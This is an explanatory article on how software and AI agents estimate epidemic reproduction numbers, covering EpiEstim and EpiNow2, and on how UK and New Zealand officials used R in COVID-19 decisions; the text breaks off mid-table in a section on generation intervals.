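# Automated and AI-Assisted Reproduction-Number Estimates in Epidemic Policy

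## What a reproduction number is and how software estimates it

The reproduction number (R) is the average number of people one infected person infects. Epidemiologists use it to summarise how a disease is spreading, because new infections rise when R is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. R was a technical measure that became widely reported in the news during the COVID-19 pandemic. The British government published an official range for R from May 2020 until December 2022.

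Nobody can observe the reproduction number, R, directly, so every published value comes from a model that infers it from counts of cases, hospital visits or deaths. Software does most of this estimation. Some programs run on a schedule with fixed settings, and others use machine learning to predict case counts. In the newest arrangement, an AI system chooses the method and writes the analysis code.

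### Reproduction numbers, growth rates and intervals

The basic reproduction number, R0, is R at the start of an epidemic, before anyone is immune or has changed their behaviour. The effective reproduction number, Rt, is R at time t, given the current immunity, behaviour and control measures. In the simplest epidemic models, Rt is the rate at which an infectious person transmits, multiplied by the share of the population still susceptible and the average duration of infectiousness. If R0 is 4 and half the population becomes immune, Rt falls to 2 without any change in behaviour.

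*Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* (Pellis, Birrell and colleagues, 2022) adds a control reproduction number, which excludes the effect of immunity and so isolates the effect of restrictions. In the paper's example, R0 is 4 and restrictions lower the control reproduction number to 2. The epidemic then declines once more than half the population is immune, but if restrictions are lifted, it grows again unless more than 75% are immune.

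Researchers also use the name Rt for two slightly different things. The instantaneous reproduction number is the ratio of today's new infections to the current infectiousness of everyone infected earlier. The case reproduction number is the average number of people that someone infected today will eventually infect, so it can't be measured until those later infections happen. *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics* (Cori, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013) likens the instantaneous number to life expectancy in 2013, which statisticians can calculate at once from current death rates, and the case number to the actual life spans of people born in 2013, which will take a century to measure. Real-time software mostly estimates the instantaneous number.

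Suppose 100 people are infected and each round of infection takes exactly five days. If Rt is 1.2, above the threshold of 1, they infect 120 people, who infect 144, and after 25 days the newest round contains about 249. If Rt is 0.8, the successive rounds are 80, 64, 51, 41 and 33.

The growth rate (r) is the proportional change in new infections per day. In the example, an Rt of 1.2 means growth of about 3.7% a day and an Rt of 0.8 means a decline of about 4.4% a day. Rt does not include the length of a round of infection, so the same Rt of 1.2 would mean growth of only 1.8% a day if each round took ten days instead of five. An article in Plus, an online mathematics magazine, shows HIV and measles curves with the same reproduction number but growth rates of 0.002 and 0.06 per day, which mean doubling times of nearly a year for HIV and under twelve days for measles. British officials came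 to publish both measures together. The UK Health Security Agency's *The R value and growth rate* (2022), the last release in the series, put R for England at 1.0 to 1.2 and growth at between 0% and 4% a day.

Converting a growth rate into a reproduction number requires the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infection of someone they infect. This interval varies from pair to pair, so models use a distribution of values. Because the moment of infection is usually not observed, epidemiologists often substitute the serial interval, the time between the onset of symptoms in one person and in someone they infect. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, note that the two intervals have the same mean but usually a different spread, and that for COVID-19 the serial interval can be negative,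 because some people develop symptoms before the person who infected them. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, distinguish the interval that belongs in a model from those that contact tracers record when they look forward from an infector or backward from a new case, and warn that confusing them can produce a wrong reproduction number.

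### The renewal equation

Most real-time estimates of Rt rest on one formula, the renewal equation. It gives today's expected infections as Rt times past infections, weighted by how infectious those people are now:

E[I(t)] = Rt × [w(1)·I(t−1) + w(2)·I(t−2) + w(3)·I(t−3) + …]

Here I(t) is the number of new infections on day t, and E[ ] marks an expected value. The weight w(s) is the probability that a transmission happens s days after the infector was infected. These weights add up to 1 and make up the generation interval distribution. The sum in square brackets is the total infectiousness on day t. Demographers use the same equation for births, with mothers' fertility at each age in place of patients' infectiousness at each stage of infection.

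Suppose 20% of a disease's transmissions happen one day after the infecting person caught it, 50% after two days and 30% after three. There were 20 new infections yesterday, 16 the day before and 10 the day before that. Total infectiousness today is 0.2 × 20 + 0.5 × 16 + 0.3 × 10 = 15. If 18 people catch the disease today, the estimate of Rt is 18/15, or 1.2.

The equation also fixes the relation between R and the growth rate. If infections have been growing steadily at rate r, then the number s days ago was smaller than today's by a factor exp(−rs). Putting that into the renewal equation and cancelling today's infections from both sides leaves

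1 = R × [w(1)·exp(−r) + w(2)·exp(−2r) + w(3)·exp(−3r) + …]

so that, once the interval distribution is settled, each value of R has exactly one matching growth rate. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, give the solution for the most common choice, a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b: r = b(R^(1/a) − 1). The spread of the distribution matters as well as its mean. With R at 2 and a mean interval of five days, r is about 0.14 per day if every interval lasts exactly five days, but 0.20 per day under the simplest textbook model, in which intervals vary widely.

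### The Cori method, step by step

Cori and colleagues used the renewal equation to build a method that needs only a series of daily counts and an interval distribution. They released it as an Excel spreadsheet and as EpiEstim, a package for the programming language R. Gostic and colleagues later compared the method with two others on synthetic epidemics, where the true Rt was known, and recommended it for near real-time use. It tracked even abrupt changes in transmission, though under ideal conditions, with the correct generation interval and every infection observed on the day it occurred.

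The user begins by choosing a time window. Dividing one day's count by one day's infectiousness, as in the example above, gives very jumpy results, so the method assumes that Rt stays constant over several days and pools the data from those days. Cori and colleagues used a one-week window for all five of the historical epidemics in their paper. They also tried other lengths for the 1918 influenza in Baltimore. Estimates from one-day windows were too erratic to show a trend, while four-week windows gave a smooth curve that dropped below 1 later than the others. Lengthening the window reduces noise but adds delay, so there is no single correct length. The British modelling groups that Pellis and colleagues describe chose windows ranging from 5 to 28 days.

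The software next needs an interval distribution, which in practice is nearly always that of the serial interval, because surveillance systems record symptoms rather than infections. The serial interval varies widely between diseases. Cori and colleagues used a mean of 2.6 days for influenza, 8.4 for SARS and 22.4 for smallpox.

The software then adds up the cases in the window. It also calculates total infectiousness for each day from the earlier cases and adds up the daily values over the same window. (Cori's manual for EpiEstim, *Estimate Time Varying Reproduction Numbers from Epidemic Curves*, uses the term "overall infectivity".) Dividing the first sum by the second already gives a rough estimate of Rt.

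What remains is to combine the sums with a prior, the range of values that a Bayesian model assumes for a quantity before it takes in any data. The method uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers with a shape a and a scale b, whose mean is a × b. EpiEstim's authors set a to 1 and b to 5, which gives a prior mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. The reason for choosing a gamma curve is mathematical convenience. If daily cases follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, then the probability of the observed counts is proportional to

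Rt^(cases) × exp(−Rt × infectiousness)

and the gamma prior is proportional to Rt^(a−1) × exp(−Rt/b). Multiplying them only adds the exponents, so the result is another gamma distribution, and no simulation is necessary. Its shape is a + cases and its rate is 1/b + infectiousness. The web appendix to *A New Framework and Software* gives the full derivation. The estimate is the mean of this new distribution:

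mean Rt = (a + cases) / (1/b + infectiousness)

Suppose there are 100 cases in a week, and the total infectiousness over the week is 95. The shape becomes 1 + 100 = 101 and the rate becomes 0.2 + 95 = 95.2, so the mean is 101/95.2, or about 1.06. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing Rt if the model and its prior are right, runs from roughly 0.86 to 1.28. The probability that Rt is above 1 is about 0.7. A headline that the epidemic is growing, based on the estimate of 1.06, would therefore have about a 30% chance of being wrong, even with a perfect model.

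More cases narrow the range. Keeping the ratio of cases to infectiousness the same and changing only the size of the epidemic gives:

| Cases in window | Total infectiousness | Mean Rt | 95% credible interval | Probability that Rt is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1.13 | 0.57 to 1.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 95 | 1.06 | 0.86 to 1.28 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 | 0.95 |

The standard deviation divided by the mean is 1/√(a + cases), where a is the prior's shape parameter, so the relative precision depends only on a and the number of cases in the window. Reducing that ratio to 0.3 takes 11 cases, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 99. This is the basis for the web appendix's advice to wait until a full window and one mean serial interval have passed and at least 12 cases have appeared. The wait can be long for a slow disease, and was up to four weeks in the 1972 smallpox outbreak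 in Kosovo.

The prior also explains why the mean in the table rises to 1.13 when there are only ten cases, since a prior mean of 5 pulls the estimate upwards when data are sparse. Choosing a high prior mean is cautious in a growing outbreak, because a result below 1 then has to come from the data. It is less suitable at the end of an outbreak, when cases and infectiousness both approach zero and the estimate drifts back towards 5. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, which also relies on EpiEstim, uses a prior mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 5 and a window of three days. With that prior, the ten-case example gives 1.05 instead of 1.13. At 100 cases, the estimates from the two priors differ by less than 0.01.

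The credible interval leaves out some uncertainty unless the user adds it. EpiEstim can repeat the calculation over many plausible serial intervals, and when Cori and colleagues did this for Baltimore, the central estimates moved by 3% or less but the ranges widened. The method also assumes that ascertainment, the share of infections that surveillance detects, is constant. If surveillance always detects one infection in five, both sums shrink by the same proportion and the average estimate hardly changes, but a change in that share during the window shifts the estimate. *Real-time estimation of the epidemic reproduction number* (Nash, Nouvellet and Cori, 2022) reviewed how people apply EpiEstim, surveyed some of its users, and found that the quality of incoming case counts was among the main problems.

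### What EpiNow2 adds

The Cori formula ignores delays and treats each count as if transmission happened that day, but real surveillance data record infections later. *Behind the Model*, a guide to the Rt estimates of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists the average delays that CDC modellers assumed for COVID-19 as 4.2 days from infection to symptoms and another 4.2 days from symptoms to an emergency department visit. A visit today therefore reflects an infection that happened, on average, more than a week ago. Shifting the whole curve back by eight days corrects for this only roughly, because delays vary between patients and spread the effect of a sudden change in transmission across many days of data.

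EpiNow2, another R package, deals with this by running the process forwards. According to *Model definition*, part of its documentation, the model starts from a possible path for Rt and uses the renewal equation to generate the infections that would follow. It spreads those infections over later days according to the delay distributions and multiplies by the share of infections that get reported to get the counts a health department would expect to receive. Then it compares these with the actual counts. A fitting algorithm repeats this for many paths and favours those that reproduce the data well, and the spread among them becomes the credible interval.

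The package corrects for two other reporting problems in the same calculation. First, counts for the most recent days are typically too low because some cases have not yet been reported. Correcting for these missing cases is called nowcasting. If past records show that 60% of a day's visits reach the database within two days, then 60 visits on record for the day before yesterday suggest a final total of about 100. Without this correction, an epidemic can seem to be declining whenever someone checks the latest counts. Second, clinics and laboratories report less at weekends. The model estimates a separate multiplier for each day of the week so that a low Sunday count is not treated as a fall in transmission.

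By default, EpiNow2 assumes that Rt changes gradually from one day to the next and estimates from the data how fast it changes. This assumption, technically a Gaussian process on the logarithm of Rt, smooths the estimates in place of the fixed window used in EpiEstim. Like the choice of window, it affects how quickly a real change shows up.

The software still depends on a user who knows the disease. *Model features*, a reference page by epiforecasts, the group behind the package, lists the defaults: a generation interval of exactly one day, no delay from infection to report, and no correction for missing recent reports. Users normally override these, but the software would still produce an estimate if they didn't. With a one-day generation interval, Rt equals the daily growth factor, so the epidemic in the first example, growing at 3.7% a day with five days between infections, would have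 an estimated Rt of 1.04 instead of 1.2. Both values indicate growth, but a control measure would have to prevent about 4% of transmission to stop that growth if Rt were 1.04, and about 17% if Rt were 1.2.

### Estimating, forecasting and deciding

An estimate of Rt describes transmission that has already happened, so forecasting cases requires an assumption about the future that cannot come from the data. Pellis and colleagues point out that the Cori method on its own only transforms the curve of past infections and cannot run beyond the last data point.

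The usual way to forecast infections from an Rt estimate is to assume that Rt will stay the same and apply the renewal equation again. *A simple approach to measure transmissibility and forecast incidence* does roughly this, with Rt estimated over the last two, three or four weeks. In the three-day example above, with 18 infections today after 20 and 16, total infectiousness tomorrow will be 18.4, and an unchanged Rt of 1.2 gives a forecast of about 22 infections. If a school closure tonight cuts Rt to 0.8, the same equation gives about 15, even though today's estimate is still 1.2.

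A forecast can also be made without Rt, by fitting a curve to recent counts and extending it. EpiNow2 has an option that models infections directly as a smooth curve, projects the curve forward, and then computes Rt from it. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model estimates Rt correctly. Two models with the same estimated growth rate of 3.7% a day will forecast nearly the same counts for next week, but if one assumes five days between infections and the other ten, their Rt estimates will be 1.2 and 1.44. In a simulated Ebola epidemic, Parag and colleagues assumed a generation interval a third too short and found that the estimates of Rt moved noticeably, while the growth rates derived from them stayed mostly stable.

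A forecaster can wait three weeks and compare the prediction with the counts, but no one can check an Rt estimate this way because the true value is never observed. CDC modellers instead simulated epidemics with a known Rt, added realistic delays, and checked whether their software recovered it. This tests the software, but it cannot show that the intervals and delays fed into it are right for a particular outbreak.

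Rt is only a small part of deciding how to respond to an epidemic. UKHSA warned that an R of 1 with 100,000 people infected is a very different situation from an R of 1 with 1,000. The renewal equation also does not include hospital capacity, the severity of the disease or the harm restrictions cause.

### Three kinds of automation

An automated pipeline is software that fetches data, fits a model and produces estimates on a schedule, with or without a human check. The model is usually an ordinary statistical one such as EpiNow2. People choose the method, the interval distribution, the delays and the priors beforehand, and the software applies those choices every day or week. It does the downloading, fitting and plotting, which is a lot of work when there are dozens of regions. At CDC the pipeline performed thousands of runs in the 2023–24 respiratory season, each for one disease, place and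 date, and staff adjusted one of the model's settings by hand in fewer than ten. They checked the incoming data far more often, reviewing the emergency-department reports every week. If a hospital had stopped reporting, they could drop the unusual values, leave that hospital out, or withhold the state's estimate.

A machine-learned forecaster replaces the equations with a trained model, such as a neural network. Its developers train the model on past epidemic curves, often along with other data such as weather or mobility, to predict future values from recent ones. They still decide what to predict, what to train on and how to score errors, but training replaces the step in which a modeller specifies how past infections give rise to new ones. The model may never represent a generation interval, and its direct output is usually a number of cases or hospital admissions. Estimating Rt then requires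 putting the predicted infections through the renewal equation, with a generation-interval distribution from another source.

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that plans steps, writes and runs code, and reports results. Given a spreadsheet of cases and a request for the current Rt, it may choose between EpiEstim and EpiNow2 or write its own estimator, take a serial interval from memory or from a paper it finds, decide how to handle a missing week, and draft the paragraph interpreting the result. With a pipeline, people make these judgements. An agent makes them again for each request, so two runs on the same spreadsheet can rest on different assumptions.

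| Step | Scheduled pipeline | Machine-learned forecaster | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the method | Person, in advance | Person picks the type of model; training does the rest | Agent |
| Setting intervals, delays and priors | Person, in advance | Often absent | Agent, unless the request fixes them |
| Writing the code | Person | Person | Agent |
| Fetching data and running the model | Software | Software | Agent |
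| Handling strange or missing data | Person or fixed rules | Person or fixed rules | Agent, unless a person steps in |
| Typical output | Rt, often with a short forecast | Forecast counts | Whatever the user requested, with a written interpretation |

Expert review is a check of the data, assumptions, code and output by people who know the disease and the surveillance system. An organisation can add it to any of the three or leave it out. The amount to review varies. With a pipeline, reviewers can examine the settings once and then concentrate on new data, as the CDC staff did, whereas an agent's settings may be new each time.

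A health department could also combine these kinds by asking an agent to write an EpiNow2 script and then running that script on a daily schedule. If the agent left the generation interval at its one-day default and nobody read the code, the same error would affect every estimate.

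## How governments have used reproduction numbers in decisions

On 10 May 2020 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first steps out of England's COVID-19 lockdown and a new Covid alert level. He said the level would depend primarily on R and the number of coronavirus cases. Over the following weeks ministers, councils and head teachers cited R to explain their decisions. Some new estimates changed a decision, while officials cited others to support decisions they had already made.

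### Alert levels and published ranges in the United Kingdom

A new body, the Joint Biosecurity Centre, ran the alert system. About ten modelling groups in universities and at Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency, estimated R. A panel called SPI-M compared their results and agreed a range, which it passed to SAGE, the scientists who advised ministers during the emergency.

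The early ranges were wide. In May the government put R for the UK between 0.5 and 0.9, according to Assembly Research Matters, a blog by researchers at the Northern Ireland Assembly. If each round of infection takes five days, new infections halve every five days at an R of 0.5 but take about a month to halve at 0.9. Scotland's range was 0.7 to 1, and the Welsh figure was around 0.8. Northern Ireland's First Minister quoted 0.79 and said it had to fall further before restrictions could begin to lift. The estimates were not precise enough to justify the second decimal place. When the Northern Ireland Department of Health (2020) plotted R from hospital inpatients at the end of June, it noted that other inputs gave somewhat different values.

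The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed how the four nations presented R and was mostly complimentary. It approved of ranges and single decimal places because they conveyed uncertainty, and it praised a Welsh fan chart. It criticised publishers for calling a range a "consensus value" without explaining the term, and for leaving readers unable to tell whether a small shift since the previous week was a real change. The regulator also wanted publishers to explain how far the estimates depended on modelling assumptions. It advised anyone speaking in public about R to give the number of infections alongside it, to avoid treating estimates as fact, and to be especially careful when infections were very low.

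Official ranges for the English regions first appeared on 12 June. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, a minister explained that a range extending above 1 meant that growth in a region's epidemic could not be ruled out, not that the epidemic was necessarily growing. The government added growth rates over the summer. In August the Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) concluded that the uncertainty intervals reported for R until then were too narrow. It recommended giving R and the growth rate together for each region.

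*Real-time Nowcasting and Forecasting of COVID-19 Dynamics in England* (Birrell, Blake and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that a team from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge ran every day during the first wave. For 19 June, it estimated R for England at 0.88 and new infections at 4,260 a day, down from 16,700 on 3 June. According to the modellers, these milder results led the UK's chief medical officers to agree to lower the alert level to three.

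The epidemic's decline accounts for only part of that fall. The model estimated that infections were shrinking by 3% a day, which would have cut them by about 38% in sixteen days, but the estimate fell by 74%. The rest must have come from newer data and from a change to the model that allowed susceptibility to infection to vary with age.

### The estimate of 1.01 for North West England

The government had asked English primary schools to take back three year groups from 1 June 2020. On Friday 5 June, with many schools in the North West planning to reopen more widely the following Monday, the PHE and Cambridge team published an update estimating R for the region at 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.83 to 1.18). Pellis and colleagues, who include members of the team, put the probability that R was above 1 at 51%, so growth and decline were almost equally likely under the model.

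The team fitted its model mainly to daily deaths. It also used antibody results from blood donors and contact patterns updated with Google mobility data. Deaths follow infection by about three weeks on average, and registering them takes more time. Pellis and colleagues explain that the death data therefore contained almost no information about the latest two weeks. To estimate current R, the team assumed that changes in mobility and school attendance translated directly into changes in transmission. In an estimate for 3 June, the death data could not yet show the effect of the partial reopening two days earlier.

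The same model's estimate of R for the North West on 10 May had been 0.73, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.76. The jump to the June estimate was far larger than the May margin of error, but part of this apparent jump may reflect a change in the model. Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that the May estimates were over-precise, and by June they had altered the model so that transmission could vary more over time. The June interval was nearly six times as wide as the May one.

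Other modellers were less worried about the region. The BBC's *Coronavirus: Is R number balanced on knife edge?* reported that the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, which also advised the government, put R there at 0.8. SAGE sources told the BBC that no region was above 1, though some were "very close". ITV News' *Worries that crucial 'R' number 'could be as high as one* (2020) reported that week's official range as 0.7 to 0.9 for the UK and 0.7 to 1 for England. However, *CoMix Weekly Report 14*, which derived R from a survey of people's daily contacts, put the region's median above 1 for three weeks running, with wide intervals.

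| Source | Date | R for North West England |
|---|---|---|
| Birrell and colleagues | 10 May | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.76) |
| Birrell and colleagues | 3 June | 1.01 (0.83 to 1.18) |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | Early June | 0.8 |
| Official range | Published 12 June | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Official range | Published 19 June | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Birrell and colleagues | 19 June | 0.84 (0.69 to 1.02) |
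| *CoMix Weekly Report 14* | Three weeks to 1 July | Median above 1, wide interval |

The figure of 1.01 reached the public without passing through the panel. The team sent its results to SPI-M as one contribution to an agreed range, but also published them on its own website. Schools and councils saw the website figure a week before there was any official regional range to compare it with. The figure came from people who knew the disease and the data well, not from unsupervised software, but it had not been compared with other groups' estimates. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to latest COVID-19 nowcast and forecast* that day, Sheila Bird, a statistician formerly at the same Cambridge unit, called the results "the opposite of reassuring" because R was not assuredly below 1 in any region, but said SPI-M would need to reconcile them with other estimates.

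### Cause or justification

Pellis and colleagues say that "a single, highly uncertain metric" clearly guided the local decision to keep schools closed in Greater Manchester. But local documents and news reports from that week, which cover a wider area than Greater Manchester, show that R's role varied from place to place.

In some places the estimate seems to have changed decisions about schools. The public health director in Blackburn with Darwen had approved the return of nursery and reception classes, but then advised schools to wait until at least 22 June. This Is Lancashire reported the reversal together with the new figure. A primary school in Westhoughton, near Bolton, also delayed its wider opening. Its letter to parents cited an R "over the critical value of 1", and This Is Lancashire found no suggestion that Bolton's public health team had advised schools to delay.

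Tameside, in Greater Manchester, is a less clear-cut case because the regional R was only one of the council's stated reasons. Its public health director "strongly" advised head teachers to delay reopening. According to the BBC's *Coronavirus: North-west England schools delay reopening*, the council also cited local information that infection rates remained higher and that health services were stretched. In a joint statement, the Cheshire and Merseyside Directors of Public Health said they had considered the return to school in light of the rise in R, and they supported head teachers who had already paused.

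Elsewhere, councils had made their decisions before the estimate was published. Liverpool, Gateshead and Hartlepool had announced in May that they would not reopen schools on 1 June, and Bury had publicly opposed that date, as This Is Lancashire reported. Cheshire West and Chester Council's *Council responds to increase in north west 'R' rate* cited the estimate of 1.01 in support of the cautious approach the council had already adopted. The estimate cannot have caused these earlier decisions, but it may have made them easier to defend. The researchers at the Northern Ireland Assembly had anticipated this in May, when they wrote that regional administrations could now use their own R to support a departure from national policy.

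One way to judge whether an estimate caused a decision or only justified it is to ask whether the decision would have changed if the estimate had been 0.95. It plausibly would have in Blackburn and Westhoughton, but it would not have in Liverpool, which had made its choice weeks earlier. Tameside's case is less clear because it gave more than one reason in its statement and did not specify how much weight each carried.

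New Zealand's officials used R to support easing restrictions. The country imposed strict measures in August 2021 after the Delta variant reached Auckland, and the prime minister and the director-general of health repeatedly cited R. On 13 September the government announced that restrictions had brought R "down to consistently below one" and that it would relax Auckland's rules on 21 September. The government gave R as the reason, but the announcement doesn't show whether ministers would have eased the rules anyway.

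Steyn and Parag (2024), in *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number*, later refitted the Auckland case counts with several versions of the standard software. With EpiEstim's default one-week window, the central estimate stayed below 1 until 30 September, nine days after the easing. When they let the data determine the amount of smoothing, the estimate passed 1 on 20 September, the day before the easing. Cases kept rising until mid-November. The analysis is retrospective, so it does not show what officials could have known on the day, but it shows that a default setting can determine whether an estimate is above or below 1 in the week a government acts.

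### The dispute over R as a policy trigger

R appeals to governments because it has a single, easily remembered threshold and shows how much transmission they must prevent. If R is above 1, control measures must prevent a share 1 − 1/R of transmission to stop growth, which is half when R is 2 and two-thirds when R is 3. Calculating that share from a growth rate also requires a generation interval.

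British modellers used R this way before the first lockdown. Birrell and colleagues fitted their model to deaths up to 15 March 2020 and projected the epidemic's course if measures cut transmission by 24%, 48% or 64%. Even with the largest cut, they projected an R of 1.2 in London, with an interval of 0.83 to 2.1 and only a 19% chance that it would be 1 or less. An R of 1.2 after a 64% cut implies an R of about 3.3 before it, so bringing R down to 1 would have taken a cut of roughly 70%, based on the central estimate. The modellers calculated that the country needed an 81% cut to be 95% certain of a sustained decline. They later estimated that lockdown had achieved a cut of about 75%, taking R in England from 2.6 to 0.61.

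The objections are to using R as an on/off switch, with restrictions imposed when it is above 1 and lifted when it is below 1. This ignores how many people are infected, as UKHSA pointed out in its warning about an R of 1. British officials never relied on R alone, since Johnson's alert level also depended on case numbers, although public discussion often focused on R alone.

R can also rise while infections are falling. Suppose 1,000 people are infected in the community, where R is 0.6, and 100 in care homes, where R is 0.95, and the two groups do not infect each other. The combined R is 0.63. After six rounds of infection, about 47 people in the community and 74 in care homes are infected, and the combined R is 0.81. Infections have fallen by almost 90% and nobody has changed their behaviour, but R has risen because most of the remaining infections are in care homes. The BBC gave this as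 a possible reason for the rise in England in June 2020, and ITV News reported that hospitals and care homes were raising the national figure. Closing schools would have done little to reduce transmission inside care homes.

The estimates also arrive late. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School, told the BBC in June 2020 that it could take some time to detect a rise in R, and called the delay "really concerning". Jewell and Lewnard, in *Policy Implications of Estimates of the Reproduction Number*, argue that reproduction numbers are "retrospective at their core" and may not be the best guide to future action. They think a successful intervention in a major outbreak has to begin before the number of cases seems to justify it. They would put more effort into surveillance, especially repeated surveys of the population, than into refining an average.

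Pellis and colleagues prefer the growth rate to R for judging whether an epidemic is growing or whether a recent measure has worked, because it comes more directly from the data and responds sooner. They also criticise the idea of an "R budget", in which each relaxation uses up a fixed amount of the gap between R and 1, because the effects of separate measures do not simply add up. For example, two measures may each leave most chains of transmission intact when used alone but break them when used together.

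In his response, *Invited discussion*, the modeller Adam Kucharski accepts that R can be slow to reflect sudden changes, but defends it as a quantity with a clear epidemiological meaning that helps interpret the effect of control measures. Jewell and Lewnard note that growth rates have many of the same problems as R. Both measures depend on counts that change when testing changes.

In *Authors' reply to the discussion of 'Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time'*, Pellis, Birrell and colleagues (2022) conclude that growth rates and R serve different purposes. In the 2012–13 measles outbreak in Wales, for example, cases in some areas were doubling almost weekly, which showed how urgently the authorities had to act, while R determined how many more people they had to vaccinate. Pellis and colleagues also concede that UK advisers had used rough R budgets to help their discussions, and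 call for work on when the approximation is good enough.

This answer seems right, and it counts against using R as a trigger. R passes 1 when the growth rate passes zero, so a government that only wants to know whether infections are rising gains nothing by converting the growth rate into R, which requires an extra assumption about the generation interval. R is more useful once a government has decided to act and needs to know how much transmission to prevent.

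### A rule for acting on an uncertain estimate

Governments have to act before they can be sure, whichever measure they watch. The Northern Ireland Assembly researchers noted that if the estimate is too high, people bear unnecessary restrictions, and if it is too low, a government eases restrictions too early and more people die. A simple decision rule weighs these two mistakes against each other.

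Let p be the probability that Rt is above 1. Let C be the loss from imposing restrictions when the epidemic would have declined anyway, and D the loss from waiting when the epidemic is growing.

| | Rt is above 1 | Rt is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | No avoidable cost | C |
| Wait | D | No avoidable cost |

Restricting has an expected avoidable cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has one of p × D. Restricting is better when p × D is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

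p > C / (C + D)

If delay would do four times as much harm as needless restriction, a government should act once the chance of growth reaches 20%. If needless restriction would do three times as much harm as delay, the threshold is 75%. Two governments that both estimate a 51% chance of growth can therefore be right to make opposite decisions. A government that acts whenever the central estimate passes 1 is in effect using a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

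PHE and Cambridge estimated that in early June 2020 R was 1.01 in the North West and 1.00 in the South West, so the probability of growth was about one half in both. But they also estimated 4,170 new infections a day in the North West and 778 in the South West. Paul Birrell, who led the modelling, told the BBC that the North West was "more worrying" for that reason. Suppose that delaying school reopening needlessly does 3 units of harm in either region, and that reopening while infections are growing does harm in proportion to their number, at 1 unit in the South West and 5.4 in the North West. The units are invented, but the ratio between the regions comes from the model. Reopening should then be delayed if the probability of growth is above 75% in the South West or 36% in the North West. Schools should therefore reopen in the South West but not yet in the North West, even though R is almost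 the same. By 19 June the model's probability of growth in the North West was below 15%, so under the same rule schools there should have reopened too.

The North West result is sensitive to uncertain inputs, however. The BBC gave no interval for the London School's estimate of 0.8. If that estimate implied a 5% chance of growth, giving the two models equal weight would lower the probability to 28%, which is below the threshold and would reverse the decision. The infection counts were also uncertain. Bird noted that the model's total for England was three times the Office for National Statistics' household survey estimate of 5,600 a day. If the North West figure was too high by the same factor, the loss from waiting would be 1.8 units instead of 5.4, and the threshold would rise to 63%, which would be enough by itself to reverse the decision.

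In Auckland, two governments with identical estimates could have acted 18 days apart because they chose different thresholds. When Steyn and Parag estimated the smoothing from the data, the 95% interval first extended above 1 on 13 September, the central estimate passed 1 on 20 September, and the whole interval lay above 1 on 1 October. These dates correspond roughly to probabilities of 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% that the reproduction number was above 1. Acting on the earliest date would make sense only if delay did at least 39 times as much harm as needless restriction. Steyn and Parag cite an estimate that the strict measures cost Auckland NZ$56 million a day. At that rate, a needless week would cost about NZ$390 million, and the harm from a week's delay would have to exceed NZ$15 billion.

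The rule gives the same answer for an R of 1.01 as for an R of 1.5, although delay does far more harm at 1.5. It does not account for whether the restriction would work. At an R of 1.18, the top of the North West interval, stopping growth would have required preventing 15% of transmission, and keeping some year groups at home might not have achieved that. The rule also leaves out what a government can learn by waiting. Sebastian Funk of the London School told the BBC that a day above 1 did not concern him but a couple of weeks would, which is reasonable when infections are low and another week of data would narrow the range.

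The rule also depends on an accurate probability that R is above 1, which a central estimate alone does not provide. Suppose R is estimated at 0.95 and the threshold for acting is a 20% chance that R is above 1. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, that chance is less than 1%, and the government should wait. If the standard deviation is really 0.1, the chance is 31%, and the government should act.

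## How assumptions and surveillance data shift an estimate

Noise and bias can both distort an estimate of R and the estimated probability that R is above 1. Noise comes from chance, scatters estimates on both sides of the true value, and shrinks as cases accumulate. Bias comes from a wrong assumption or a change in surveillance. It pushes estimates in one direction, and collecting more cases of the same kind does not remove it. Researchers measure both on simulated epidemics, where they know the true Rt.

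### The generation interval

The same growth rate can fit different values of R, depending on the generation interval. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) describes the step from growth rate to R as ambiguous because several equations link the two. Each equation corresponds to a different assumption about the generation interval.

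For a gamma-distributed interval the link is short to derive. Under steady growth at rate r, the renewal equation requires that R times the average of exp(−rt), taken over all generation intervals t, equals 1. If the gamma distribution has shape a and rate b, that average is

∫ [b^a / Γ(a)] × t^(a−1) × exp(−bt) × exp(−rt) dt = (b / (b + r))^a

because multiplying the two exponentials gives another gamma curve, with rate b + r instead of b. So R = (1 + r/b)^a, which is the earlier gamma formula solved for R. A gamma distribution has mean m = a/b and variance s² = a/b², which means that a = m²/s² and b = m/s². Substituting these gives

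R = (1 + r s²/m)^(m²/s²)

Plus prints the same formula in slightly different notation. The formula needs only the mean and standard deviation of the generation interval, which is convenient because epidemiologists seldom know the exact shape of its distribution. *A practical generation interval based approach to inferring the strength of epidemics* explores gamma approximations with examples based on Ebola, rabies and measles.

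If cases double every ten days, r is ln 2 / 10, or 0.069 per day. The table shows the formula's results for three plausible intervals for a slow disease, and then for an epidemic in which cases halve every ten days.

| Mean interval (standard deviation) | R if cases double in ten days | Share of transmission to prevent | R if cases halve in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days (4) | 1.8 | 44% | 0.51 |
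| 12 days (5.3) | 2.2 | 54% | 0.40 |
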